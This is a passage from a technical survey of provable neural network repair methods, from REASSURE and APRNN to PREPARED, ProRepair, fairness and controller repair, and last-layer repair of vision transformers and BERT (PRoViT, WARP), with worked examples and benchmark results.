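REASSURE corrects every input in the repaired linear region, but in the 784 dimensions of a digit image, hardly any other image falls into the same region. The lack of generalisation also follows from the locality guarantee, since a repair that leaves distant regions unchanged cannot correct the same kind of error there.

### How the patches add up

Each patch also makes the network larger. If a network has n inputs, H hidden units and k outputs, a patch for one region adds

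(n + 1)(H + k) + 1

parameters, by Tao and colleagues' count. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs, that is 164,851 parameters, nearly twice the 89,610 in the original. When they repaired 500 linear regions in a deeper classifier, it grew from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million. Classifying a single image then took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory.

These figures include every inequality, although many may be redundant. In HCAS, which has three inputs, Fu and Li found that each region needed only 3.28 of its 125 inequalities on average, which reduced a patch to 66 parameters. The 87 patches still nearly tripled the size of the network, which has about 3,000 parameters. Fewer inequalities are likely to be redundant in 784 dimensions.

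For large networks, Fu and Li start the patch at a late hidden layer, where there are fewer values to process. They repaired the modified AlexNet from its third-last hidden layer with about 500,000 new parameters, 0.1% of what a patch starting from the pixels would have needed. After repairing 50 photographs, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for the decoupled method. But the locality guarantee applies to the values in that layer. Two very different images can produce similar values there, so the repair may affect both.

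### APRNN and its activation conditions

A network repaired with APRNN has the same layers and units as the original, so it runs at the same speed and existing verifiers can check it. But changing a weight in an ordinary network can switch units on or off, a problem that decoupling avoided. APRNN handles this by adding conditions to the linear program that hold each unit in a chosen state.

Tao and colleagues use the network

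y = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5

as an example. They require an output between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5, where the existing outputs are 0.25 and −0.25. The unknowns are the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ into the hidden units, the units' constants b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the constant c in the output. At −1.5 only the first unit is on, and APRNN requires this to remain so:

−1.5w₁ + b₁ ≥ 0, −1.5w₂ + b₂ < 0, −1.5w₃ + b₃ < 0.

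As long as these conditions hold, the output at −1.5 is exactly

0.5(−1.5w₁ + b₁) + c = −0.75w₁ + 0.5b₁ + c,

which is linear in the unknowns. The input −0.5 gives similar conditions. The solver changes w₁ from −1 to −0.4 and c from −0.5 to −0.2, and the outputs become 0.1 and −0.1.

In a deeper network, one linear program can change all the weights of one layer, plus the constants of that layer and every later one. The later weights must stay fixed because they multiply values that already contain unknowns, whereas constants are only added. Units in later layers also need activation conditions, since the repair changes their inputs. The program minimises the change in both the outputs and the parameters.

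### Why the corners are enough

For region repair, APRNN requires the same activation pattern at every corner of the specified polytope. The input to a first-layer unit is a linear function of x, and every point in the polytope is a weighted average of the corners. An input that is positive at every corner is therefore positive throughout the polytope, and likewise for negative inputs. So every first-layer unit keeps its state across the polytope, and the layer's output is linear in x. The inputs to the second layer are then linear too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Since the whole network is linear on the polytope, output inequalities that hold at the corners hold everywhere in it.

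Sotoudeh and Thakur had to list the linear regions inside a polytope and constrain the corners of each. APRNN has to constrain only the corners of the polytope itself, because it moves the borders between regions outside the polytope.

Suppose the example network must also give an output between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Correcting only the two ends gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 at those points, but 0.53 at x = 2, where the second unit switches on. APRNN first changes that unit from ReLU(x − 2) to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which moves the border to x = 3. It then adjusts the output weights, and the output rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4. In deeper networks, it moves the borders out of the polytope in stages, solving one linear program for each group of layers, so a repair can change the weights of several layers.

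### Repairs that APRNN misses

Any network that APRNN returns meets the specification, but the activation conditions exclude valid repairs that use other activation patterns. If the solver finds no solution, then no repair exists with the chosen pattern and layers, though one may exist with a different pattern or different layers.

In an example from Tao and colleagues, the original network outputs 0.5 for every x above 2, and the repaired network must output at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. A straight line that meets the first two requirements reaches at least 0.6 at 3.5, so no repair can keep all three inputs in one linear region. APRNN fails if it holds each input to its original activation pattern, but succeeds if the user asks for the second unit to be off at 2.5, which puts a region border between 2.5 and 3. The decoupled method cannot do this because its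 borders are fixed. However, trying every pattern would require the search that APRNN avoids by using a linear program.

The choice also matters in practice. Ma and colleagues used APRNN on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate a property about distant, slow intruders, and it repaired eight. One of the failures was a network that Tao and colleagues had already repaired for five properties, including this one. Tao and colleagues had divided the input space into 27,600 pieces, each with its own activation pattern, whereas Ma and colleagues used just over 500.

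### Tests on images

Tao and colleagues repaired each of three classifiers on 100 foggy digits, once with APRNN and once with their own, faster version of the decoupled method. The table gives drawdown on clean digits and generalisation to other foggy digits, both in percentage points, and the repair time.

| Hidden layers | APRNN | Decoupled network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 units | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.1 / 23.3 / 187 s |
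| 8 of 100 units | 2.7 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.6 / 9.2 / 11 s |
| 8 of 200 units | 1.4 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 s |

APRNN did less damage and generalised better on all three, although it was slower on the two deeper networks. It also corrected how two larger image classifiers, ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million), labelled 50 of the hard photographs from Hendrycks and colleagues. Each repair took about an hour or less, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.3 points for ResNet152 and 0.7 points for VGG19. The decoupled method ran out of memory on both networks.

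The results were much worse for activation functions that are curved near zero. One of these, Hardswish, is linear only below −3 and above 3, so APRNN has to move every unit's input into one of those ranges. Repairing a Hardswish network on 100 foggy digits lowered its accuracy on clean digits by 25 points. With GELU, which many language models use, accuracy fell by 42 points.

To test region repair, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit eight that a classifier got wrong and rotated each to seven angles from −30 to 30 degrees. The seven versions of each image are the corners of a polytope, and APRNN made the classifier label everything inside it as an eight. The repair took 59 seconds and did not reduce accuracy on clean digits. Accuracy on other foggy eights, rotated in the same way, rose from 37% to about 98%.

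The guarantee doesn't cover every rotation up to 30 degrees, because blending two rotated pictures overlays them instead of producing a picture at an angle in between. Tao and colleagues tested the intermediate angles separately, and accuracy on those rose from 36% to about 99%. All of these test images were eights, so the results don't show whether the repaired classifier now mistakes other foggy digits for eights.

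### Whole regions of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu suits APRNN well because each box has only 32 corners. Tao and colleagues chose 24 boxes in which one network violated its safety properties. They required the network to satisfy the properties throughout each box and to give a single advisory within it. The second requirement closes a gap in Sotoudeh and Thakur's treatment of the "weak left" property, where corners could receive different allowed advisories. The guarantee also covers boxes with volume instead of flat slices.

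The repair took 56 seconds and also corrected all 169,625 known violations outside the boxes. However, 1.7 million (0.6%) of the about 284 million inputs that had satisfied the properties no longer did. The decoupled method, which could use only 1,368 points sampled from the boxes, corrected 92.6% of the outside violations and introduced violations on 0.45% of the previously correct inputs.

Tao and colleagues then covered the entire input space of the five properties that apply to this network. They divided it into boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, with six corners each. APRNN repaired the network on all 27,600 simplices in 102 seconds, and it now provably satisfies the five properties everywhere they apply. The researchers call it "provably safe", but the properties restrict its outputs only in certain situations, so it could still give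 poor advice in others. They do not report how much the repair changed the rest of its advice.

### The cost of listing corners

APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. Tao and colleagues tested how many dimensions APRNN could handle on a small digit classifier. They chose d pixels in an image of a foggy digit and required the correct label for every combination of changes of up to 0.1 in those pixels. With 16 pixels, the box has 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds (about 3.7 hours). When they instead divided the image into blocks and shifted all the pixels in a block together, they could handle up to 14 blocks within their limit of 20,000 seconds.

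Ma and colleagues later found that repairing a network over a 16-dimensional region required a linear program with over a billion coefficients, more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. Each corner of the region adds a condition for every unit, so a single layer of 100 units already produces 6.5 million conditions. At about 150 coefficients per condition, that makes roughly a billion coefficients.

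Tao and colleagues report a drawdown below 0.5 points in all their 16-pixel repairs, which used five images, but Ma and colleagues ran 20 repairs on different images and found drawdowns of up to 20 points in 16 dimensions. One of their repairs had no solution and another ran out of memory. Below ten dimensions, the largest drawdown was 1.3 points.

REASSURE repairs one of the network's existing linear regions at a time without listing its corners, but an input region large enough to be useful can contain an enormous number of linear regions. APRNN can repair a region the user chooses if it has few corners. Neither method can guarantee the right label when all 784 pixels of a digit may vary, so later methods replace exact corners with approximate bounds.

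## Repair over larger input regions with approximate bounds, 2024 to 2026

Bound propagation starts from limits on a network's inputs and computes limits on the outputs of each layer in turn. It doesn't have to list the corners of an input box or the network's linear regions, so it can handle a box in which all 784 pixels of a digit image vary. PREPARED (2024) and ProRepair (2025) repair networks using this method, which verifiers already used to check them.

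### Bounds on a single ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 2. The graph of ReLU(z) is flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to 2. A straight line through its two endpoints never falls below the graph, and the horizontal line at 0 never rises above it:

0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (2/3)(z + 1).

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it allows an output of 2/3 although the ReLU outputs 0. For a general range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be kz for any k from 0 to 1. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the range needs no approximation.

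Replacing the ReLUs with these lines, layer by layer, gives a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each network output in terms of the network's inputs. The minimum and maximum of a linear function over a box are easy to find, because each input is set to its lower or upper limit depending on the sign of its coefficient.

The resulting limits are usually too wide, but they always contain the true outputs, so a faulty network cannot pass the check. For example, a specification might allow outputs up to 5 when the network's true maximum on the box is 3. A computed upper limit of 4 proves that the network is correct on the whole box. If the computed limit is 6, it is too loose to show whether the network meets the specification, even though it does.

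In repair, loose bounds also lead to larger changes than necessary. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example that is small enough to work out by hand:

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂).

Here x₁ lies between 0 and 8, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and y must never be negative. Each hidden value can reach 14, which gives a lower limit for y of 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. But the two values can't both reach 14 for the same input, and their sum never exceeds 16, so the true minimum of y is −0.6.

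A repair based on an upper bound of 28 for the sum has to shrink both output weights from 0.1 to about 0.036 in magnitude. The sloping lines account for the inputs that h₁ and h₂ share, which lowers the bound to 19.6, so shrinking the weights to 0.051 is enough. With the exact maximum of 16, they only need to shrink to 0.0625. All three repairs are valid, but the first changes the weights by 1.7 times as much as necessary.

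### Verify, correct and verify again

Many earlier region repairs used the kind of loop that stalled for Goldberger and colleagues on ACAS Xu. A verifier finds a violation (a counterexample), the repair method corrects it, often by retraining, and the verifier checks the region again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, cite examples from 2010 onwards and prove that the loop always ends for linear models and for single ReLU units if the verifier returns the worst violation each time. The loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. They could not determine whether it always ends for full networks on bounded regions.

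If the verifier may return any violation, the repair loop can fail even on the model θ − x, which must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The parameter θ has to reach 1, but the verifier could return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on towards 1/2. If each correction raises θ only enough to fix that violation, θ never passes 1/2. This mattered little in practice. Boetius and colleagues found that verifiers that stop at the first violation usually led to faster repairs of ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, because finding the worst violation took longer.

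### PREPARED and limits that move with the weights

Repair cannot directly use the lines that verifiers use, because changing the weights before a ReLU changes the range of its input z. The upper line (2/3)(z + 1), for example, is valid only while z stays between −1 and 2. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, therefore treat the limits on z as unknowns. Their tool, PREPARED, solves one linear program for the new weights and the limits together.

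Take the one-unit network ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = 0, and let x range from −1 to 2. The output can reach 2, but suppose the specification allows at most 1.5. Whatever w is, the largest value of wx is −w or 2w. With t as an upper limit on wx and s as an upper limit on the output, the constraints are

t ≥ −w, t ≥ 2w, s ≥ t + b, s ≥ 0, s ≤ 1.5.

All of these are linear in the unknowns w, b, t and s. Any solution is a valid repair, because s cannot be smaller than the true maximum output. The smallest total change to w and b lowers w to 0.75 and leaves b at 0. The repaired network is correct for every x in the range, although the program contains no particular x.

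Lower limits on a ReLU are less precise. A linear program cannot express the choice between the two cases of max(0, z), so PREPARED uses the lower limit on z multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, fixed in advance.

PREPARED changes the weights of only the first layer it edits, along with the biases of that layer and later ones, as APRNN does within each of its linear programs. In later layers, the bounds on the inputs are already unknowns, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the program nonlinear. The user can also leave the early layers unchanged. The size of the program then depends only on the remaining layers, which makes it feasible to repair large networks.

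Tao and Thakur prove that the program takes polynomial time in the size of the network, with no corners to list. In exchange, they lose the ability to prove that no repair exists, because the solver may fail to find a solution when the bounds are too loose.

### What PREPARED repaired

The largest test used networks from the 2022 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. PREPARED repaired all 423 cases in which a network violated a property, most within 10 seconds and all within 45. Tao and Thakur also tested two other repair methods, alternating each with a verifier for up to ten minutes per case. APRNN succeeded in 117 cases, and DL2, a training method that penalises violations of a logical property, succeeded in 185. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED repaired 62 of 66, compared with 48 for APRNN and 45 for DL2.

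The competition supplies no data for testing accuracy, so these results don't measure drawdown, and a repair could count as a success even if it made the network useless for its original task.

The tests on image classifiers measure drawdown. One CIFAR-10 classifier with 17.2 million parameters mislabelled 50 foggy pictures. The repair had to make it label each picture correctly, even when every pixel value varied slightly. The tests measure generalisation by counting the correct labels on 200 versions of the same pictures with other amounts of fog. SABR, one of the comparison methods, trains networks to resist small disturbances.

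| | Pictures repaired, of 50 | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Other versions correct, of 200 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 | 79.24% | not reported | – |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 189 | 88 s |
| DL2 with a verifier | 50 | 73.59% | 197 | 4,780 s |
| SABR with a verifier | 50 | 57.10% | 200 | 38 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 113 | 20 s |

The networks trained with DL2 and SABR have the same guarantee as PREPARED's, because training stopped only when a verifier had confirmed all 50 regions. PREPARED's main advantage over DL2 is therefore speed. It was also 1.7 points more accurate, but generalised slightly less well. The trade-off between accuracy and generalisation was larger on TinyImageNet, with a network of 51.9 million parameters. PREPARED repaired all 50 pictures and lowered accuracy only from 28.85% to 28.16%, but it got 149 of the 200 other versions right. SABR got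 192 right but lowered accuracy to 20.24%.

The regions in these tests have thousands of dimensions, far more than APRNN's 16, but they are very thin. In the CIFAR-10 test, each pixel value could vary by half a brightness level. Image files normally store whole levels, so the region around a stored picture contains no other stored picture. In the TinyImageNet test, the limit was one level.

PREPARED also repaired a 12-layer BERT transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The specification required the classification to stay correct under small changes to the numbers that represent a sentence's words. With the smaller of two disturbances, a verifier could certify 60 of 66 sentences before the repair and all 66 after it. The repair took about 16 minutes. With a disturbance five times as large, the verifier could certify all but one or two of 26 sentences before the repair and all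 26 after it. Accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52% in the first test and to 82.42% in the second. Neither APRNN nor DL2 reached full certification. The tests show that PREPARED runs on a transformer, but few sentences lacked certification before the repair, and some of those may already have been safe because the verifier's bounds are also approximate.

### ProRepair and the box of features

ProRepair returns to the loop of counterexamples and verification, but corrects the counterexamples with gradient descent instead of a solver. Ma and colleagues divide the network into early layers, which turn an input into internal values called features, and later layers, which turn the features into scores. They argue that changing the later layers, as most provable methods do, alters how the network classifies the features of every input. In one classifier with a backdoor, APRNN lowered accuracy by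 nearly 40 points when it repaired the later layers, while ProRepair lowered it by 1.5 when it repaired the early layers.

A region repair runs as follows:

1. Bound propagation through the whole network identifies the input in the region that looks worst. ProRepair runs the network on this input to check that it really violates the specification.
2. ProRepair then looks for a small box of features that the later layers handle correctly throughout. It starts with a box around the features of the bad input and computes bounds on the later layers' outputs. If the bounds do not prove the box correct, ProRepair moves its centre to the point in the box that the bounds rate best, and tries again.
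3. Gradient descent changes the early layers so that the features of the bad input move towards the centre of the correct box. The later layers stay fixed, so the box remains correct.
4. A verifier checks the region. If it cannot prove the region correct, ProRepair cuts the region in half and repeats the process on the parts that remain unproved.

The cut goes through the input with the highest score, which is

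(width of the input's range) × (sum of the absolute slopes of the unproved bounds in that input).

An input with a range of 10 and a total slope of 0.1 scores 1, while an input with a range of 2 and a total slope of 3 scores 6. Halving the second input's range tightens the bounds more. A smaller region also makes step 1 more reliable, because on a large region the input that looks worst may be harmless.

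The proof comes from the final verification, as in the older loop, so ProRepair cannot show that its change is the smallest possible or that no repair exists. Unlike the older loop, it gives the training a target and has a way to tighten the bounds where they fail.

### Thirty-six ACAS Xu networks

Ma and colleagues ran their main test of ProRepair on the 36 ACAS Xu networks. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking 4.4 seconds on average and 21 seconds at most. APRNN had repaired eight of them, taking 20 to 26 seconds for each. ProRepair divided the property's input region into 150 parts on average, compared with over 500 for APRNN.

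The researchers finished some of these proofs with an exact verifier, which they called when the number of parts first reached 100 and again each time that number doubled. For 24 of the 36 networks, the process ended with 101 to 142 parts, which suggests that the exact verifier completed many of the proofs soon after its first call. Drawdown is unknown here too, because the training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public.

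On digit images with 16 varying pixels, the most APRNN could handle, ProRepair finished each repair in under a second. On CIFAR-10, APRNN's limit was nine varying dimensions. ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts with 20 or 40 varying dimensions, 48 of 50 with 120, and 41 of 50 with 160. Average accuracy stayed at about 76.3% throughout.

Ma and colleagues also repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary by up to 0.001 each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of the step between adjacent brightness levels, so these regions are small even though they have many dimensions. Nobody has yet repaired a digit classifier for every change that a person would overlook.

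For lists of inputs, ProRepair was 5 to 2,000 times as fast as the earlier provable methods. Across several digit classifiers, each repaired on 100 corrupted images, it took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 9 for the decoupled method and 269 for APRNN. It lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 10.4 for the decoupled method and 9.0 for APRNN. The classifiers it repaired got 85% of other corrupted images right, compared with 67.2% and 71.8% for the other two methods. The largest speed-ups were on classifiers with backdoors, where 50 examples were enough for a repair and each repair took at most about two seconds.

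Given a list of errors to correct, ProRepair stops once the network passes. The slower methods use a solver that can also prove that a change is minimal or that no repair exists, but an owner who only wants the listed errors corrected has little reason to wait for such a proof.

### When splitting does not end

ProRepair stops and reports failure once it has more than 10,000 parts. It then returns no network, and the failure does not show whether a repair exists.

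Splitting can continue for several reasons. The bounds may be too loose to prove even a correct region, and halving one dimension at a time tightens them slowly when there are many dimensions. Cutting each of 160 dimensions once would produce 2¹⁶⁰ parts, so the exponential growth that stopped APRNN can recur in the number of parts. Training may also correct one part and spoil another, since all parts share the same weights. ProRepair can also fail at an earlier step if it finds no correct box or gradient descent runs out of rounds.

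ProRepair works better with better choices about where to cut and with better verifiers. When Ma and colleagues always cut the input with the widest range, regardless of its effect on the output, the tool repaired 34 of the 36 ACAS Xu networks and needed 358 parts on average. They attribute its failures in high dimensions to the verifier and report that stronger verifiers let it handle more dimensions.

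### Fairness as a region

Some fairness requirements can be written as region specifications. A classifier that decides on loans might have to give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in gender or age. For each applicant x, the region S(x) then contains everyone who matches x on all other attributes, or nearly matches if the user allows small differences. ProF, the tool from the two-unit example above, repairs a network on the regions around every applicant in a list.

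The requirement is a choice, because the score must be at least zero throughout the region or below zero throughout it. ProF handles this with a mixed-integer linear program, which allows some unknowns to take only the values 0 and 1. If L and U are the lower and upper bounds on the score, z is 0 or 1, and M is a very large number, the constraints are

L ≥ −M(1 − z) and U < Mz.

When z = 1, the constraints require L ≥ 0 and leave U practically free; when z = 0, they require U < 0 and leave L free. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for such programs, but ProF needs only one 0-or-1 unknown per listed applicant.

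Before solving the program, ProF trains the early layers to narrow the bounds on the features in each region, using some training data to preserve accuracy. The program then finds the smallest change to the last layer that guarantees consistent answers under the narrowed bounds. On four datasets, Ma and colleagues report that ProF reduced unfair treatment by an average of 95.93% across the full data and 93.16% across the whole input space. The best earlier results were 71.44% and 72.67%. The proof covers only the regions around the listed applicants, and the averages measure how well the repair extends to everyone else.

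Consistency is also a narrow notion of fairness. A classifier that rejects everyone satisfies it, so ProF has to preserve accuracy separately.

### Controllers

A controller's output affects its next input. If a car is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle, correcting the controller's output at that moment won't prevent a collision, so the repair has to change the outputs from several steps earlier.

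Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, which searches backwards from a possible safety violation for an earlier decision to change. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on. When a box touches the unsafe set, ReachECO looks for another action that avoids that set. If none exists, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that stays safe for one step longer. A solver then combines the corrections, because two of them may assign different actions to the same cell.

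The returned controller is safe from every starting state in the specified set, either for a chosen number of steps or, if the reachable boxes stop growing, forever. Under stated assumptions, the search always ends. If it tries every action, it also finds a repair whenever one can be proved safe using the approximate boxes.

Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO on five cruise controllers that had to avoid hitting the car in front. They first gave it only the definition of a crash, with full braking as the only correction to try. ReachECO made all five controllers provably safe forever in 19 seconds on average, and changed about 13% of their actions. When the researchers also supplied the states from which a crash is unavoidable, the time fell to 2 seconds and the share of changed actions to 8%. With the same information, alternating verification and fine-tuning also produced safe controllers,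 but changed 97% of their actions.

A second car controller had caused no accident in 1,000 simulated runs, but the bounds could not rule one out after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and completed the proof. The simulations may have missed a rare accident, or the danger may have existed only in the loose bounds. In the second case, the repair changed the controller's behaviour only so that the proof would succeed. The systems in these tests have few dimensions, and searching many steps back takes a lot of computation.

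A different problem arises when a controller was provably safe but somebody places a new obstacle in its way. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start by repairing the proof. The proof is a second network B, called a barrier certificate, which is at most zero on the starting states, positive on unsafe states, and satisfies

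B(next state) ≤ λB(current state)

on all other states, with λ between 0 and 1. A system that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state.

The method changes the certificate B only near the new obstacle. It first solves a linear program for the certificate's last layer. If this fails, it also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both networks locally. To cover the whole area with finitely many constraints, it uses a grid of states and adds a margin for how much the functions can change between grid points.

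Lv and colleagues placed five new obstacles in each of four simulated systems, and the method restored safety every time. After all five, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than before. Retraining everything finished within two hours in only three cases, where repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast, or 17.3 times on average. The linear program alone was never enough for the first obstacle. In two of the systems, that obstacle required local retraining, which brought the total time to over 5 minutes in one and over 15 in the other. Later obstacles were mostly easier because each repair could start from the certificate repaired for the previous obstacle.

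## Guarantees for transformers and language models, 2024 to 2026

Most provable repair methods rely on linear regions, which transformers lack because their attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear. Researchers seeking guarantees for transformers have mostly changed the last layer or the one before it, where the mathematics stays simple.

### What attention does to the linear pieces

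Attention replaces the value at each position in a sentence with a weighted average of values from all positions. In the notation of *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), it computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V are matrices derived from the layer's input and d is a fixed size. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total.

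Take a sentence of two words, each represented by a single number, x for the first and 0 for the second. Let Q, K and V all equal the input, and let d be 1. The output at the first position is then

x · eˣ² / (eˣ² + 1), where eˣ² means e raised to the power x².

This is 0 at x = 0, about 0.73 at x = 1 and about 1.96 at x = 2, whereas a linear function through the first two points would reach only 1.46 at x = 2. No part of the curve is straight, so there are no linear regions with corners to check.

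*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presented the first verification algorithm for transformers. The algorithm had to handle products and quotients of quantities that all vary with the input, and the output at each position also depends on the input at every other position. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) adds that products of varying quantities are hard to express in convex problems, which include linear programs. Normalisation adds another division because it divides each vector by its own spread.

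REASSURE's patches and APRNN's activation conditions both require linear regions, so neither method can repair attention layers, which are not piecewise linear. Even for a finite list of inputs, solving for new weights that produce the queries and keys would put products of unknowns inside an exponential. Bound propagation can still enclose the nonlinear functions between linear bounds, and PREPARED used this approach to repair BERT.

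### The last layer and PRoViT

None of this affects the last layer. If the earlier layers stay unchanged, a given input always arrives there as the same list of numbers h, called the hidden state. The score of class c is w_c · h + b_c, so the logit gap between the correct class y and a competitor c is

(w_y − w_c) · h + b_y − b_c.

This is linear in the last layer's weights and constants, no matter how large the changes are or what the earlier layers compute. Goldberger and colleagues' last-layer repair therefore applies to transformers without new theory.

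The size of transformers makes them difficult to repair with guarantees. The last layer of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer that distinguishes 1,000 classes, has 769,000 weights and biases. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024) found that the usual linear program ran out of memory when given more than 700 images.

PRoViT changes only the weights of classes that occur in the repair set. For each image, the correct class must score higher than the other classes in the set and higher than any class scored before the repair. The remaining classes keep their old scores, so the correct class outscores them too. For 700 images from 14 classes, this leaves 10,766 unknowns and cuts the time from 28,115 seconds (nearly eight hours) to 261 seconds. The second condition is stricter than necessary, so PRoViT can miss a repair that the full program would find.

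The researchers repaired a larger model, ViT-L/32, on 2,000 pictures from four classes with added fog, frost, snow or glare. The linear program lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.01 points and raised accuracy on other weather-damaged pictures of those classes by 43.8 points. Fine-tuning only the last layer until the model classified all 2,000 pictures correctly lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.22 points and raised accuracy on the other weather-damaged pictures by 53.4 points. A round of fine-tuning followed by the linear program lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.08 points and raised weather-damaged accuracy by 49.1 points. These three methods each took about nine minutes or less. Fine-tuning every layer took over two hours and lowered ordinary accuracy by 76.8 points.

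The weather-damaged test pictures all belong to the repaired classes, and the ordinary pictures have no added fog or snow. These measurements therefore can't show whether the repaired network mislabels foggy pictures of other classes, for example as "traffic light".

Last-layer repair also works better on some networks than others. On the same kind of task, the linear program lowered ordinary accuracy by 11.3 points for ResNet152 and 1.0 point for VGG19, while fine-tuning the last layer lowered it by 78 and 56 points. Nawas and colleagues don't know why last-layer repair works so much better on vision transformers.

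### WARP and the layer before the last

A text classifier with two classes has a much smaller last layer, with 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights in BERT. *WARP*, published in April 2026, argues that this is too few to satisfy many constraints at once, so it changes the preceding layer instead, which has 768 × 768 weights.

The output of that layer passes through an activation function σ, either ReLU or tanh, before it reaches the last layer. The logit gap is therefore no longer linear in the weights W, and WARP replaces it with its tangent. If v is the input to the layer and ΔW the change, then

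gap(W + ΔW) ≈ gap(W) + (w_y − w_c)ᵀ J ΔW v,

where J is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of σ at each unit. Sotoudeh and Thakur made a formula of this kind exact by decoupling the network. WARP keeps the ordinary network and accepts an error that grows with the size of the change.

To limit the number of unknowns, WARP writes the change as ΔW = UB. The columns of U are the two main directions of the layer's output (its top singular vectors), and B is unknown. With β as the list of entries of B, each round solves the quadratic program

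minimise (ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …)

subject to

aᵢ · β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 − gapᵢ for every faulty input i,

pₖ · β ≥ 0.3 − gapₖ for every input k to preserve,

ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The vectors aᵢ and pₖ come from the tangent formula. Each ξᵢ allows a correction to fall short in one round, with a penalty set by λ. WARP then recomputes the tangents at the new weights and repeats.

An example with one weight shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose the gap is 2·tanh(w) − 1 and has to reach 0.5. At w = 0 the gap is −1 and the slope is 2, so the tangent line reaches 0.5 at w = 0.75. The true gap there is only 0.27. A second round brings it to 0.47 and a third to 0.499. In the experiments, WARP needed four to six rounds.

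The argument about the small last layer doesn't explain WARP's results, because B has 1,536 entries (two directions times 768 inputs), the same as the number of weights in the last layer. The paper reports 3,072 unknowns, but that is the count for LoRA, the fine-tuning method it compares against, which learns both factors of a small change to a weight matrix.

### Which of WARP's guarantees depend on the approximation

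WARP comes with three guarantees, and they rest on different foundations.

WARP's guarantee for the faulty inputs doesn't depend on the tangents, because WARP stops successfully only when the real network gives every faulty input a gap of at least 1. This stopping rule is the whole proof, which is sound but doesn't show that the loop will ever stop.

The guarantee for the preserved inputs depends on the approximation, because the program constrains the tangent rather than the true gap, so the researchers checked the true gaps afterwards. On a sentiment task with 800 preserved sentences, the required gap of 0.3 held for 798 in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and for 786 in BERT. The exceptions were still classified correctly. On a second task, all 200 preserved inputs kept the gap.

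The third guarantee is a radius within which the answer can't change. If moving v by a distance r changes the gap by at most L·r, then the answer is safe as long as v moves no further than

gap / (2L).

WARP sets L to ‖W‖·‖W_c‖, where W_c is the last layer's weight matrix and each norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as this L allows, but the factor of 2 in the formula more than covers the error. If the true gap is used, the radius doesn't depend on a linear approximation.

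The guaranteed radius is also very small. On the sentiment task, it averaged 0.222 for DistilBERT and 0.020 for BERT. When the researchers moved v in random directions, the answer typically first changed at 25 times the radius in DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times in BERT. They conclude that the true robustness far exceeds the guarantee, but an attacker wouldn't choose directions at random. The radius also measures distance between internal values, not between sentences. Of 1,207 sentences that attackers had altered to cause errors, only five lay within 20 radii of a repaired sentence in DistilBERT. In BERT, all of them lay far outside that range.

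### What WARP repaired

The researchers repaired each model on 47 to 108 altered sentences. The two tasks were judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. WARP and fine-tuning of all layers corrected every listed error, while LoRA corrected between 46% and 92%. Each table cell gives percentage accuracy on ordinary inputs that the model classified correctly before the repair, then on altered sentences it had not seen.

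| | LoRA | Fine-tuning all layers | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 97.5 / 56.7 | 93.6 / 50.2 | 91.4 / 69.0 |
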